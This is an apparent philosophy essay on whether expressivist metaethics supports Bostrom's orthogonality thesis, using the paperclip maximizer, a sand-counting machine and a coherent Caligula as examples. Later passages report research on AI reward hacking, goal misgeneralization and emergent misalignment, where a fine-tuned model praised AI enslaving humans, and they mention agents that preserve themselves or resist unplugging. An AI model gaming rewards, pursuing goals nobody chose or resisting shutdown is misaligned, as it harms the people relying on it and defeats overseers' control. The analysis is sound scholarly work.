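In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn treats the conditional as an attitude toward other attitudes. On one way of putting his view, someone who accepts sentence 2 disapproves of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of lying but not of getting one's little brother to lie. The con man can disapprove of this combination without disapproving of lying, just as a person can object to wearing socks with sandals without objecting to either on its own.

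The mother disapproves of lying, and she also disapproves of combining that attitude with a failure to disapprove of getting the boy to lie. If she doesn't disapprove of getting him to lie, she is in a state she disapproves of. Blackburn says she would have a "fractured sensibility" which could not itself be an object of approval. She can repair it by accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise, which are the options a valid argument should leave her.

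In 1996 Mark van Roojen objected that this explanation also makes invalid arguments count as valid. Suppose we replace sentence 2 with "It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie." On Blackburn's account, the new sentence expresses the same attitude as the old one. So if his account explains why the mother's conclusion follows from her original premises, the conclusion must also follow from the new ones, but it doesn't. A father might think that lying is wrong, and that parents who have this lopsided attitude set a bad example, but still see nothing wrong in getting the boy to lie. He falls short of his own standards, like someone who thinks murder is wrong and murders anyway, but he doesn't contradict himself, as he would if he accepted the original premises and rejected the conclusion.

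Schroeder regards this as fatal to every account of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that expressivists could adopt a stricter standard for when a sentence expresses an attitude, so that the two versions of sentence 2 no longer express the same one. That might work, but they would need a reason for the standard other than that it avoids the objection.

### Three places for "not"

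After van Roojen's paper, expressivists concentrated on a simpler case, the clash between "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong". This should be the same kind of clash as between believing that it is raining and believing that it is not. Intentions seem to clash in this way. If I intend to spend all of Monday in Paris and also all of it in London, I have made a mistake very like contradicting myself. Perhaps disapproving of inconsistent things is the same kind of mistake.

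Nicholas Unwin showed why this is harder than it looks. Starting from "Fred thinks that lying is wrong", we can put "not" in three places:

- Fred does not think that lying is wrong.
- Fred thinks that lying is not wrong.
- Fred thinks that not lying is wrong.

"Fred thinks that lying is wrong" can be negated in three places. "Fred does not think that lying is wrong" would be true if he had never considered the matter. "Fred thinks that lying is not wrong" means that he considers lying permissible, and "Fred thinks that not lying is wrong" means that he thinks people must lie. But expressivists analyze the original sentence as "Fred disapproves of lying", which can be negated in only two places, giving "Fred does not disapprove of lying" and "Fred disapproves of not lying". Neither corresponds to the thought that lying is not wrong, which is the thought that should contradict "lying is wrong".

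Schroeder gives a short proof that the thought that something is not wrong cannot be disapproval of something else, if all clashes between attitudes are to come from disapproving of inconsistent things. Take whistling, which is neither wrong nor required. "Whistling is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of some act *x* that rules out whistling. "Not whistling is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of some act *y* that requires whistling. Nobody can do both *x* and *y*, so the two sentences should contradict each other, but both are true.

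Most expressivists have responded by adding another attitude, something like tolerance, that disagrees with disapproval. But "and", "every", the past tense and combinations of them create the same shortage of places. Schroeder says that expressivists who respond this way soon need thousands of kinds of attitude. These expressivists reply that everyone has to assume some basic clashes between states of mind. That is true, but cognitivists need only one kind of state, belief, and can explain the clashes by what people believe. Expressivists who keep adding attitudes come close to saying that each sentence expresses whatever state would give it the right logic.

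In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder tries to supply the missing place for "not" by suggesting that "lying is wrong" expresses being *for* blaming people for lying. Fred can then be for *not* blaming people for lying, which is the permissive view. But "not" and "or" also apply to ordinary factual sentences, as in "Stealing is wrong or grass is green." To cover these, the account must treat the belief that grass is green as being for something too, roughly for proceeding as if grass is green. Schroeder expects further trouble with tense and with words such as "possibly" and "every", and thinks this counts against expressivism.

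Other expressivists reject his demand that the explanation use only one attitude. Dreier suggests starting from preference and distinguishing a person who is indifferent between two options from one who is undecided. Alex Silk (2015) explains the logic of normative sentences through weak preference, which ranks one option at least as high as another. The 2023 version of the encyclopedia entry describes the debate as still robust, with no agreement even on what the problem is. Some think expressivists must show that certain inferences are valid, while others think they need only explain why we reason as we do.

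### Gibbard's pairs, and a factory

Gibbard's solution in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* starts from a common model of belief. The model uses possible worlds, which are ways the world could be, complete in every detail. To believe that it is raining is to rule out every world in which it is not. Gibbard pairs each world with each complete and consistent system of norms. A system is complete if it classes every kind of act as permitted, required or forbidden, and consistent if it never both permits and forbids the same act. The content of a judgment is the set of pairs it does not rule out.

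The logical words are operations on these sets. "And" keeps the pairs that both judgments allow, "or" keeps those that at least one allows, and "not" swaps the allowed pairs for the excluded ones. "If A, then B" keeps the pairs that A excludes or B allows. Judgments are inconsistent if there is no pair that they all allow, and an argument is valid if its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion.

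Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a paperclip factory. In one possible world, w1, the factory harms people, and in another, w2, it does not. In both, building it makes the most paperclips. One system of norms, n1, forbids only harming people. Another, n2, requires whatever makes the most paperclips. The table shows which pairs of a world and a system of norms the judgment "If the factory harms people, building it is wrong" rules out.

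| Pair | Does the factory harm people? | What the norms say about building it | Does the judgment allow the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w1, n1) | Yes | Forbidden | Yes |
| (w1, n2) | Yes | Required | No |
| (w2, n1) | No | Permitted | Yes |
| (w2, n2) | No | Required | Yes |

The judgment rules out only (w1, n2). A manager who accepts it and then learns that the factory harms people must also rule out both pairs containing w2. Only (w1, n1) remains, where building is forbidden. So she must either judge that building the factory is wrong or take back something she accepted.

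Now suppose another manager starts with all four pairs open and has not accepted the conditional. When he learns that the factory harms people, he rules out the pairs containing w2, which leaves (w1, n1) and (w1, n2). He now knows everything there is to know about the factory, but both systems of norms remain open to him.

This holds however many worlds and norms there are. When a person learns a fact, she rules out every pair containing a world where the fact is false, whatever norms that world is paired with. She has to give up a system of norms only if every pair she had still left open for it contained such a world, which means she had already ruled out combining those norms with any world where the fact is true. Facts can therefore change a person's norms only through connections she has already accepted, such as the conditional about the factory. Someone with no such connections could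 learn every fact without logic requiring her to give up any system of norms.

A committed paperclip maximizer has accepted n2 outright, so it starts with only (w1, n2) and (w2, n2). When it learns about the harm, it keeps (w1, n2) and concludes, without any mistake in logic, that it must build the factory. If it had also accepted the conditional, it would have started with only (w2, n2) and been committed to believing that the factory is harmless. Learning about the harm would then have left it with no pairs. It would have had to give up either n2 or the conditional, and logic does not determine which.

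In that last case, the maximizer concludes from its norms that the factory is safe before looking at any evidence. This is odd, because wanting the factory built is a poor reason to think it will hurt nobody. Schroeder notes that Cian Dorr has used sentences mixing moral and factual words to raise problems for expressivists about knowledge, and this looks like one of those problems.

Gibbard's pairs have not ended the dispute about "not", since Schroeder argues that he still relies on more than one kind of attitude. They also do not establish expressivism because, as Dreier has observed, someone who believes in moral properties but is unsure which acts have them could use the same pairs to represent her beliefs. So the result about the factory does not depend on whether accepting n2 is an attitude or a belief. If expressivists never solve the Frege-Geach problem, that will count against their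 account of moral language, but it will not help the second manager choose between n1 and n2.

### Facts about ideal judgment

Facts about how we would judge if we were thinking well might seem more promising than facts about factories. In his Berkeley lectures, Gibbard imagines a father on a riverbank after two canoes have capsized. The father can save either his daughter, who was in the far canoe, or two children of strangers, who are nearer. Suppose a psychologist established that under ideal conditions, calm and with all the facts vividly in mind, I would judge that he ought to save his daughter. It seems to follow that he ought to save her.

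Gibbard thinks this reasoning can be sound but needs another premise. To call conditions ideal for judgment is to say that we should trust judgments made in them, and on his account, saying this expresses a plan to rely on those judgments. The psychologist's finding supports the conclusion only together with this plan. A planner without the plan could learn exactly what it would conclude after ideal reflection and treat this as one more fact about itself.

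Most of us have plans of this kind. Gibbard argues that anyone who plans over time must place some trust in what seemed obvious earlier, or she would have to rethink everything at every moment. But this is trust in one's own starting points. The sand-counter can trust its earlier conclusion that another counted grain is worth having without gaining any reason to care about the children in the river.

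### How much coherence asks of a planner

Consistency between sentences may be too weak a test, since plans can also conflict. Someone who plans to be in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya today cannot carry out both plans. Decision theorists have developed much stronger conditions for coherent choice, which Gibbard broadly accepts, though he says they are controversial.

He illustrates their strength with an example from Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose you are forced to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber pistol. How much would you pay to remove it? Now suppose there are four bullets, and you can pay to remove one. Most people would pay less in the second case. But according to orthodox decision theory, they should pay more if all they care about is surviving and how much money they will have left.

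With four bullets in a six-chamber pistol, your chance of survival is 2 in 6, and removing one bullet raises it to 3 in 6. A game with two rounds can give you the same chances. In the first round you face three bullets and cannot pay to remove any. If you survive, you face two bullets in the second round and can pay to remove both. Your overall chance of survival is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, if you do not pay, and 1/2 if you do, so the payment should be the same as in the four-bullet game. But paying in the second round empties a pistol holding two bullets, and that is surely worth more than emptying a pistol holding one.

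Coherence can therefore require a person to give up strong convictions about what to pay, because how much she wants to live constrains what else she must prefer. Someone who wanted to be shot could meet the same conditions with his preferences reversed.

According to a result that goes back to F. P. Ramsey and L. J. Savage, anyone who meets the conditions acts as if to maximize expected value on some scale. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the scale is the number of grains counted, a coherent sand-counter would prefer an even chance of counting a million grains or none, which has an expected value of 500,000, to a guaranteed 400,000. Discussing Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure was the good, Gibbard says that a coherent agent will be measuring something, though not necessarily pleasure.

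*The Politics of the Self* (Lenman 2009) quotes C. I. Lewis's definition of consistency as "the adherence throughout to what we have accepted". On this definition, what consistency requires of an agent depends on what the agent has accepted.

### A coherent Caligula

Gibbard's best-known example of a coherent agent with terrible aims is an imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula. He wants to torture people for fun, has thought this through, and has no attitudes that conflict with it. In terms of Gibbard's pairs, he accepts a complete system of norms that permits the torture and is consistent with every fact he could discover about his victims.

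Kantians deny that someone like Caligula could make torture his goal and still be consistent. Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, argues roughly that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to set herself goals, and that consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in everyone else. If this works, Caligula contradicts himself when he tortures people. But the second step is weak, because Caligula can value his own capacity because it is his, or because it leads to torture, and neither reason applies to his victims. Requiring his norms to apply to everybody doesn't help either. "Everyone is to help Caligula torture people" is a general norm, and he could accept what it would require of him if he were one of the victims.

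Gibbard says that his theory "leaves room for any coherent answer whatever" to questions of right and wrong, and that a wide range of answers are coherent. An expressivist can therefore grant that Caligula is coherent and still condemn him by her own norms, which forbid torture no matter who commits it or what the torturer wants.

Sharon Street agrees that a coherent Caligula is possible, but concludes that he would have conclusive reason to torture. She is a constructivist who holds that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from that agent's own values together with the facts. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) note that some philosophers have interpreted constructivism as a form of expressivism, but the two views differ about Caligula. For Gibbard, to say that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture is to accept norms that require him to do it, and someone can think that Caligula's values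 are coherent without accepting any such norms.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Some strange preferences may seem irrational even if they are not wicked. The standard case is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Street defends him in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), and the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and replies to it.

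In Parfit's original description, the man cares about pain in the normal way during a Tuesday. Street points out that this puts him in conflict with himself. On Monday he books an agonizing operation for the next day to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday, but at midnight his preferences change and he tries to cancel it. If coherence has to hold across time as well as at each moment, the man is incoherent, because he makes plans knowing that he will try to undo them.

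Street's other version removes the conflict by making her character, Indy, indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Street asks us to imagine this in detail. Indy feels the pain but stays calm, rather like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he may not suffer in the ordinary way. When we imagine him this way, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

The blog post objects that Indy is the wrong example. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. He may simply care about suffering, which for him never happens on Tuesdays. The post tests this with a hypothetical choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes him think it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays,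 and if he chooses Tuesday, the post argues, he looks as irrational as ever.

This seems right about Indy, but it does not show that the man who chooses Tuesday is incoherent. He could rank every possible future by how much he suffers in it, not counting Tuesdays, and make choices that satisfy every condition of decision theory. The post appeals to an intuition most readers will share, that his preference is irrational. On Gibbard's account, a person who calls the preference irrational expresses norms against it, and he need not accept those norms.

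One could add a rule against arbitrary distinctions. Scientists prefer simple theories to theories with unexplained exceptions, and perhaps rational agents should treat their goals the same way. This rule would count against the Tuesday man, whose concern for his own pain stops for one day a week. But it would not count against Caligula or the sand-counter. "Count as many grains as possible" makes no exceptions, and it is much simpler than anything most decent people want.

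### Smith's case for convergence

Michael Smith gives a more ambitious argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks that a fully rational agent would do more than make its existing desires consistent, and that fully rational agents would all end up wanting the same things to be done in the same circumstances. His argument is roughly this:

1. What a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
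2. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She also deliberates well, which includes imagining her options vividly and revising her desires until they form a more coherent and unified set.
3. Reasons are not relative to persons. If two people argue about whether there is reason to help a stranger, they disagree about a single question, and neither is merely describing her own desires.
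4. So, if there are any such reasons, fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in those circumstances.

Smith accepts that if there would be no convergence, there are no reasons of this kind. But he is optimistic that there would be, because people once disagreed about slavery and argument helped to produce wide agreement that it is wrong. He also thinks that without convergence our desires would be arbitrary, since each of us would have them only because of where we happened to start.

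Smith's requirement of unity has some force for human beings. A woman who cares about her children, her neighbours and an injured dog may find that a general concern about suffering makes sense of all three, and come to care about strangers as a result. The sand-counter's desires are already as unified as desires can be, so it has no scattered sympathies for a general concern to unify.

The agreement about slavery is also weaker evidence than it looks. The people who came to agree were human beings who already had some capacity for sympathy and had to live with one another. Gibbard thinks that norm acceptance developed because it lets such people coordinate through discussion, so he would expect argument to bring them closer together. That tells us little about agents with other feelings and no need to reach agreement. (Moral truth itself might draw able inquirers toward it, but that is a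 different argument from Smith's.)

An expressivist can also ask what Smith means by "fully rational". If he means something a psychologist could check, such as being well informed, imaginative and coherent, it is an open question whether such agents would converge, and the coherent Caligula suggests that some would not. Even if they all did, their agreement would be like the finding about the father at the river. We could use it to decide what to want only if we already planned to trust desires formed that way.

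If "fully rational" instead includes having the desires one ought to have, Smith can say that no fully rational agent wants to torture people. An expressivist can agree, since on her account this claim expresses norms against wanting to torture people. But an agent can then fall short of full rationality without being any worse at prediction, planning or means-ends reasoning.

In later work, Smith tries to get further by starting from what it is to be an agent. An ideal agent knows the world it is in and can satisfy its desires, and it depends on keeping these abilities over time. Smith argues that it would therefore want to protect and assist the exercise of such abilities, in others as well as in itself. Bostrom explains the concern for oneself with fewer assumptions, since staying in existence helps an agent achieve almost any long-term goal. The sand-counter would therefore protect its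 own abilities so that it could keep counting, but it would have the same reason to protect another agent's abilities only when that agent was helping it count.

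## Whether expressivism implies that any goal is open to any intelligence

People who discuss Bostrom's thesis sometimes treat it as a consequence of expressivism. If moral judgments express what we are for and against, a cleverer agent has nothing to discover in them, so it will presumably keep whatever goals it began with. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Moral judgments are attitudes that resemble desires.
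2. Such attitudes are independent of beliefs, so an agent with any given set of beliefs could want more or less anything.
3. Intelligence consists in forming accurate beliefs and finding effective means.
4. So an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal.

Only the claim that moral judgments resemble desires comes from expressivism, and the argument works without it. The other two premises, which are about wants, beliefs and means, together lead to the conclusion whatever moral judgments turn out to be. A philosopher who thinks that "torture is wrong" states an objective fact has as good an argument for Bostrom's thesis as any expressivist if she also thinks that desires are independent of beliefs.

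Expressivism does rule out one exception to the orthogonality thesis, a moral belief that motivates whoever holds it. Bostrom's critics hope there is such a belief, but there is none if moral judgments are not beliefs. A belief about something else might still motivate whoever holds it. Perhaps nobody can fully believe that she is about to be in agony without wanting to avoid it. That belief is about pain, not about right and wrong, so we can't use a theory of moral judgment to settle whether it can motivate by itself.

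The claim about intelligence follows Bostrom's definition. But even if intelligence consists only in good beliefs and good planning, an agent might need certain desires to acquire it. A child who cares about nothing, for example, will not learn much arithmetic. Dung says that critics of the thesis have to show this kind of dependence, namely that an agent must have specific final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

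### Where the independence of desires comes from

The claim that desires are independent of beliefs is a slightly stronger form of Humean psychology. Many expressivists combine Humean psychology with internalism to conclude that moral judgments are not beliefs. *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* (Eggers 2015) reports that philosophers widely consider this the most important and most powerful argument for non-cognitivism.

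The argument from the Humean premise to the view that moral judgments are attitudes does not work in reverse. If all shops close on Sundays and today is Sunday, the bakery is closed. But someone who finds the bakery closed cannot conclude that it is Sunday, because the baker may be ill. Similarly, a philosopher can accept that moral judgments are attitudes while doubting the Humean premise that led others to this view.

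She would need another reason to be an expressivist, and there are several. A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that moral sentences state nothing because no observation could verify them. His argument is about meaning and implies nothing about which beliefs can bring desires with them. Expressivists may need such a reason anyway, since Sinclair argues in *Expressivism and the Practicality of Moral Convictions* that no argument from the connection between moral judgment and action establishes expressivism.

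One can also accept Humean psychology without expressivism, as many externalists do. It is not even clear that Hume held both. The paper *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume* points out that carefully chosen quotations can make him look like an expressivist, a subjectivist, a moral sceptic or a utilitarian, and expresses doubt that he was straightforwardly an expressivist.

So an expressivist can reject the argument for Bostrom's thesis. She might think that "burning people is wrong" expresses horror at burning people, and that nobody can fully understand what it is like to be burned without feeling some of that horror. On her view, any agent that understood human pain well enough would have at least one decent attitude. Her view about understanding is probably false, since a skilled torturer seems to understand pain very well and enjoys causing it. But she can hold it without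 contradicting her expressivism.

### Beliefs that do not describe anything

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons defend a version of expressivism that conflicts more directly with Humean psychology. In *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism* (2000), they reject the assumption that every genuine belief represents the world as being a certain way. For example, "Bertie will mail the parcel" and "Bertie ought to mail the parcel" concern the same possible event, Bertie's mailing the parcel. Someone who believes the first has what they call an is-commitment toward that event, and someone who believes the second has an ought-commitment.

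They count both commitments as beliefs because both behave like beliefs in reasoning. We form them in response to reasons, usually without choosing to, and we can combine them, as in "Either Jeeves has already mailed the parcel or Bertie ought to mail it." But an ought-commitment does not describe a moral fact. They add that it typically disposes a person directly to act, whatever she already wanted.

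Horgan and Timmons (2018) later support this in *Gripped by authority* with a scene from Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*. Clive, a composer out walking, has just thought of the melody he needs to finish a symphony when he sees a man dragging a woman by the ankle. As Horgan and Timmons interpret the scene, Clive knows that he must help and feels this as a demand from outside himself. But he wants to save the melody, so he hurries away, and later he is ashamed.

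Horgan and Timmons argue that an ordinary desire does not feel like such a demand, since Clive feels the demand even though it goes against his desires. Accepting a norm does not usually feel like one either. Ivan Denisovich, the prisoner in Solzhenitsyn's novel, accepts the norms of bricklaying, but only because a Soviet court has sent him to a camp where he has to lay bricks. Horgan and Timmons think that comparing moral judgments to desires, norms or plans leaves out the authority that moral demands seem to have.

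If Horgan and Timmons are right, moral judgments do not resemble desires, and some beliefs motivate people without an existing desire. The argument for Bostrom's thesis then has two false premises, even though Horgan and Timmons are expressivists. A Humean might reply that whatever disposes people to act regardless of their other wants should be called a desire. An ought-commitment would then be an unusual desire that can enter into reasoning.

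Calling ought-commitments beliefs makes little difference to the orthogonality thesis. An agent can improve its is-commitments by checking them against the world, but it cannot improve its ought-commitments this way if they do not represent anything. The sand-counter could therefore have a vast and accurate stock of is-commitments and no ought-commitments. Horgan and Timmons's account allows moral beliefs to motivate, but it gives critics of the thesis no reason to expect that better knowledge of the world would produce such beliefs.

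### Judgments that are partly beliefs

Hybrid expressivists combine attitudes and beliefs in another way. On Michael Ridge's view, ecumenical expressivism, a moral judgment includes both an attitude and an ordinary belief. In one version, a woman who thinks fishing is wrong approves of whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend, perhaps an impartial and well-informed one. She also believes such an adviser would tell people not to fish. The attitude motivates her, and the belief may be true or false like any other.

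Norm-expressivism can take a similar form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, a moral sentence may express a state that combines acceptance of norms with a judgment that the act complies with them.

On a hybrid view, intelligence can change many moral judgments. If the woman learned that fish feel nothing, she might conclude that her adviser would not object to fishing, and her moral judgment would change although her attitude stayed the same. But her attitude determines which discoveries are relevant. An agent that approves of whatever a lover of paperclips would recommend can use the same intelligence to work out those recommendations, and will get better at this as it learns more about metals.

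Joyce raises a different difficulty for the claim that moral judgments resemble desires. Expressivists often begin with what people do when they speak, but Joyce argues in *Expressivism and motivation internalism* that expressing an attitude in speech does not guarantee having it. By the conventions of English, a railway announcer who apologizes for a delay expresses regret, and her apology is real even if she feels none. Likewise, a man who says that lying is wrong could express disapproval of lying without disapproving of it.

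Blackburn and Gibbard can answer that they are describing a state of mind as well as a kind of speech. The man *said* that lying is wrong without *judging* it to be wrong, just as the announcer apologized without regretting anything. This reply seems fair, but it means that expressivists need more than a theory of moral language. To conclude that anyone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation, they also need a claim about what moral judgments are. Without that claim, the sand-counter could use "wrong" with its usual meaning and express disapproval of theft, and its listeners would learn nothing about its goals.

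### Goals that no interpreter could find

Some philosophers of mind would limit an agent's possible goals for reasons unrelated to ethics. Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how anyone could work out what a stranger believes and wants. Behaviour alone does not settle this, because a strange enough belief can make almost any desire fit it. For example, a machine might move sand from one bowl to another, one grain at a time, and make a mark for each grain. It might want to know how many grains there are and believe that the marks record the number. It might also want to feed the hungry and believe that every mark makes a loaf of bread appear somewhere. Both explanations fit everything the machine does.

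To choose between such explanations, an interpreter has to favour attributing some beliefs and desires over others. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson says that we look for an interpretation on which the stranger is consistent, believes truths and loves the good, all by our own standards. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis prefers to attribute a basic desire for long life rather than a desire for long life with an exception for people born on a Monday.

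Both of them hold that what an agent believes and wants is whatever the best interpretation of this kind attributes to it. So if no reasonable interpretation could attribute a certain goal to any agent, no agent could have that goal. An expressivist can accept this view, but she must then deny that desires are completely independent of beliefs.

But the limit is not very strict. The best interpretation of the machine is that it wants to count sand, since this attributes to it true beliefs about its marks and only one odd desire. It agrees with us about arithmetic, tides and the location of Boracay. Most of what it wants in order to count sand is familiar too, including buckets, electricity and time. Interpreting it does not require assuming that its final goal is good, since nobody interprets human beings by that rule. Historians, for example, do not conclude that a cruel emperor must secretly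 have wanted to help his victims.

Greater intelligence also makes a strange goal easier to identify. If people block the path to the beach, the sand-counter builds a bridge, and if they remove the bridge, it digs a tunnel. Each detour gives an interpreter more evidence of the sand-counter's goal. A clumsy machine that bumped into things near the beach would provide much less evidence.

The goals most likely to be ruled out are those that make no difference to anything an agent does. Suppose a machine is said to want to count sand until the year 3000 and shells after that, but it never prepares for the change and is destroyed in 2500. Lewis prefers to attribute simpler desires, so he would favour saying that it wanted to count sand. An engineer might still find an instruction about shells inside the machine, and Lewis would allow that as evidence, since he lets the interpreter use every physical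 fact about the agent. The excluded goals are therefore mostly ones that leave no trace in either an agent's behaviour or its construction. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" allows for that exception, which gives very little support to a critic worried about paperclip maximisers.

### Calling a goal irrational

A critic could accept everything Bostrom says about intelligence and still argue that no fully rational agent would turn a planet into paperclips. Her claim sounds much more convincing with "rational" in place of "intelligent". *General purpose intelligence* observes that people find it plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. The draft quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started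 feeding the hungry.

On Gibbard's account, this critic is in the same position as someone who calls it irrational not to care about pain on Tuesdays. She is expressing norms about what to want, and the maximizer need not accept them. Most expressivists would make the same criticism, but it does not identify any error in the maximizer's predictions or plans.

Two engineers watching the maximizer could agree about every forecast it will make, every plan it will choose and how it will react if someone tries to unplug it. One could still call it irrational while the other calls it perfectly rational but utterly unlike us. If Gibbard is right, they disagree about what it makes sense to want. Further tests of the machine will not settle that disagreement, and calling the machine irrational does not make it less dangerous.

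The critic might object that Gibbard explains irrational beliefs in the same way. If calling a forecast irrational expresses norms for believing, then bad forecasting, like bad goals, should be only a clash of norms and not a defect. But we can describe a bad forecaster without using the word "irrational". Suppose an agent forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on fifty of them. Its forecasts are badly off, and if it relies on them, it will usually do worse at getting what it wants, whatever that is. Anyone can check this without accepting a norm about belief. By contrast, to show that the maximizer does badly by wanting paperclips, we would have to measure its success against a goal it does not share.

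Someone who rejects Gibbard's account can say that the maximizer's irrationality is a fact, and that the maximizer fails to notice a reason that really exists. She still has to explain why missing that reason would make an agent worse at prediction or planning. If it would not, her claim is consistent with Bostrom's thesis.

### Whether skill brings values with it

Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, it may be very unlikely to arise. The most developed reason for thinking so is Railton's hypothesis that moral learning and general learning depend on each other. His abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* starts from research on foraging animals, which use general learning processes to model their surroundings and what they could do there. These models include expectations about both what would happen and how good it would be. Railton thinks that moral learning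 may be another use of the same general capacities.

Railton applies the idea to machines in a later chapter, *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond properly to evidence. If it does, a generally intelligent system might not be able to lose its ethical responsiveness without serious damage to the rest of its intelligence. Part of his evidence comes from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

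An expressivist can accept all of this. When she says a system responds "appropriately" to suffering, she expresses norms for responding to it. Whether systems that learn well also come to conform to those norms is an empirical question. Blackburn already thinks people learn which features of a situation call for a response, and he could add that they learn this much as they learn which berries are ripe.

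The evidence from animals seems weaker than Railton needs, though. A foraging rat learns where to find food that is good for it. The sand-counter also needs evaluative expectations, for instance about which beaches are worth a visit, but this doesn't show that it will care how its visits affect anyone else. Dealing with people does require some knowledge of what hurts them, but someone can have that knowledge without caring about them, as blackmailers do. In psychopaths, two capacities may fail together because they depend on the same parts of the human brain, and a machine need not share that arrangement.

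Dung answers that, on the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals but not necessarily of skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best papers in ethics without caring about their conclusions. This does not fully answer Railton's suggestion, because the capacity he describes includes responding to ethical features as well as detecting them. If responding to those features includes being motivated by them, his suggestion is about goals too.

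Dung's second, more relevant argument concerns reinforcement learning, a method engineers use to train many AI systems. The system tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and gets better at obtaining a high total. The designers choose the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards. According to Dung, they can make a system excellent at collecting reward under more or less any such function, as long as rewards are not too rare for it to learn from. If they reverse the sign of every reward, the same method will teach a system to seek what it would otherwise have learned to avoid.

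Dung supports this with cases in which designers chose a poor reward function. Some systems trained on video games became very good at something pointless, moving in circles to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. If a system's reward function determines its final goal, then skill and goals already vary separately in existing machines.

That condition is doubtful as it stands. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often without the coin. They had rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it had apparently learned to reach the end. So a reward function does not determine a goal as directly as Dung's argument suggests. But the agent kept its skill while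 pursuing a goal that nobody had chosen, which is some evidence against the hope that skill will bring good goals with it.

More recent work with language models gives Railton's idea some uncomfortable support. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no such answers.

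Training on one narrow task had changed what looked like the model's values across many subjects, so the task and the values were connected. But the change did not appear when the researchers trained a model on the same insecure code and had the user ask for it for a computer security class, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. The change apparently depended on the intention that the examples suggested. The result also counts against the hope that decency is hard to remove, because a modest amount of additional training removed much of it and left the model able to write fluent answers.

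None of these systems is a superintelligence. Dung leaves open whether a simple reward, which may be enough to teach a system one game, could also teach the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. Perhaps only a few, richer reward functions could do that. If those happened to favour concern for others, Railton would be right about the systems people are likely to build. Dung also doubts how far his argument applies to systems trained by other methods, since their final goals would be harder to identify.

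### Moral reasoning without feelings

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, uses intelligent machines to criticize expressivism. Lu imagines AI systems that have worked out their own ethics instead of taking it from their designers. To count as having its own ethics, a system must be able to derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu thinks a system could do all this without emotions or desires. But emotivists hold that moral judgments express emotions, and other expressivists hold that they express attitudes or desires. So even if these theories are right about human beings, they seem unable to explain what such a machine is doing when it calls genocide wrong.

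Lu does not think cognitivists are much better off, since the machine may not have beliefs in the human sense either. Expressivists still look worse off, because it is fairly natural to say that a chess program "believes" its queen is in danger, and much less natural to say that it disapproves of anything.

An expressivist can reply by defining attitudes by their functions. A system then disapproves of lying if it is in a state that tends to stop it from lying, makes it object when others lie, and leads it to repair the damage when it has lied. The state need not feel like anything. Lu has little reason to object to this method, because Lu also defines moral reasoning, intention and reflection by their functions, without including human-like feelings.

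Lu's description of moral intention also comes close to what Gibbard means by a plan. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Lu treats an intention as a state that organizes action over time, like a plan. A person can intend to keep a promise even when she has little desire to, and Lu thinks a machine could have such an intention with no desires at all. If Lu's machine plans not to kill and also plans what to do in other agents' circumstances, Gibbard can say it judges that one ought not to kill.

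Judgments of moral wrongness are harder to attribute to the machine, because Gibbard explains them through guilt and resentment. Since he identifies these feelings partly by what they do, he could look for states in the machine that do similar things. For example, it might stop cooperating with agents that break agreements and make amends when it breaks one itself. If it has no such states, he would have to deny that it judges anything morally wrong, which may be correct if it never blames anyone.

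If expressivists define attitudes too loosely, they could mistakenly count a smoke alarm as disapproving of smoking, because it is in a state that makes it go off when there is smoke. They have to require more, such as a state that fits together with the system's other plans and changes in response to argument. Lu's requirement that the machine be able to revise its principles would supply part of this.

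If the expressivist's definition succeeds, a machine that argues brilliantly about killing but has no tendency to avoid it is another amoralist. It could still predict and plan as well as a machine that sincerely judges killing to be wrong.

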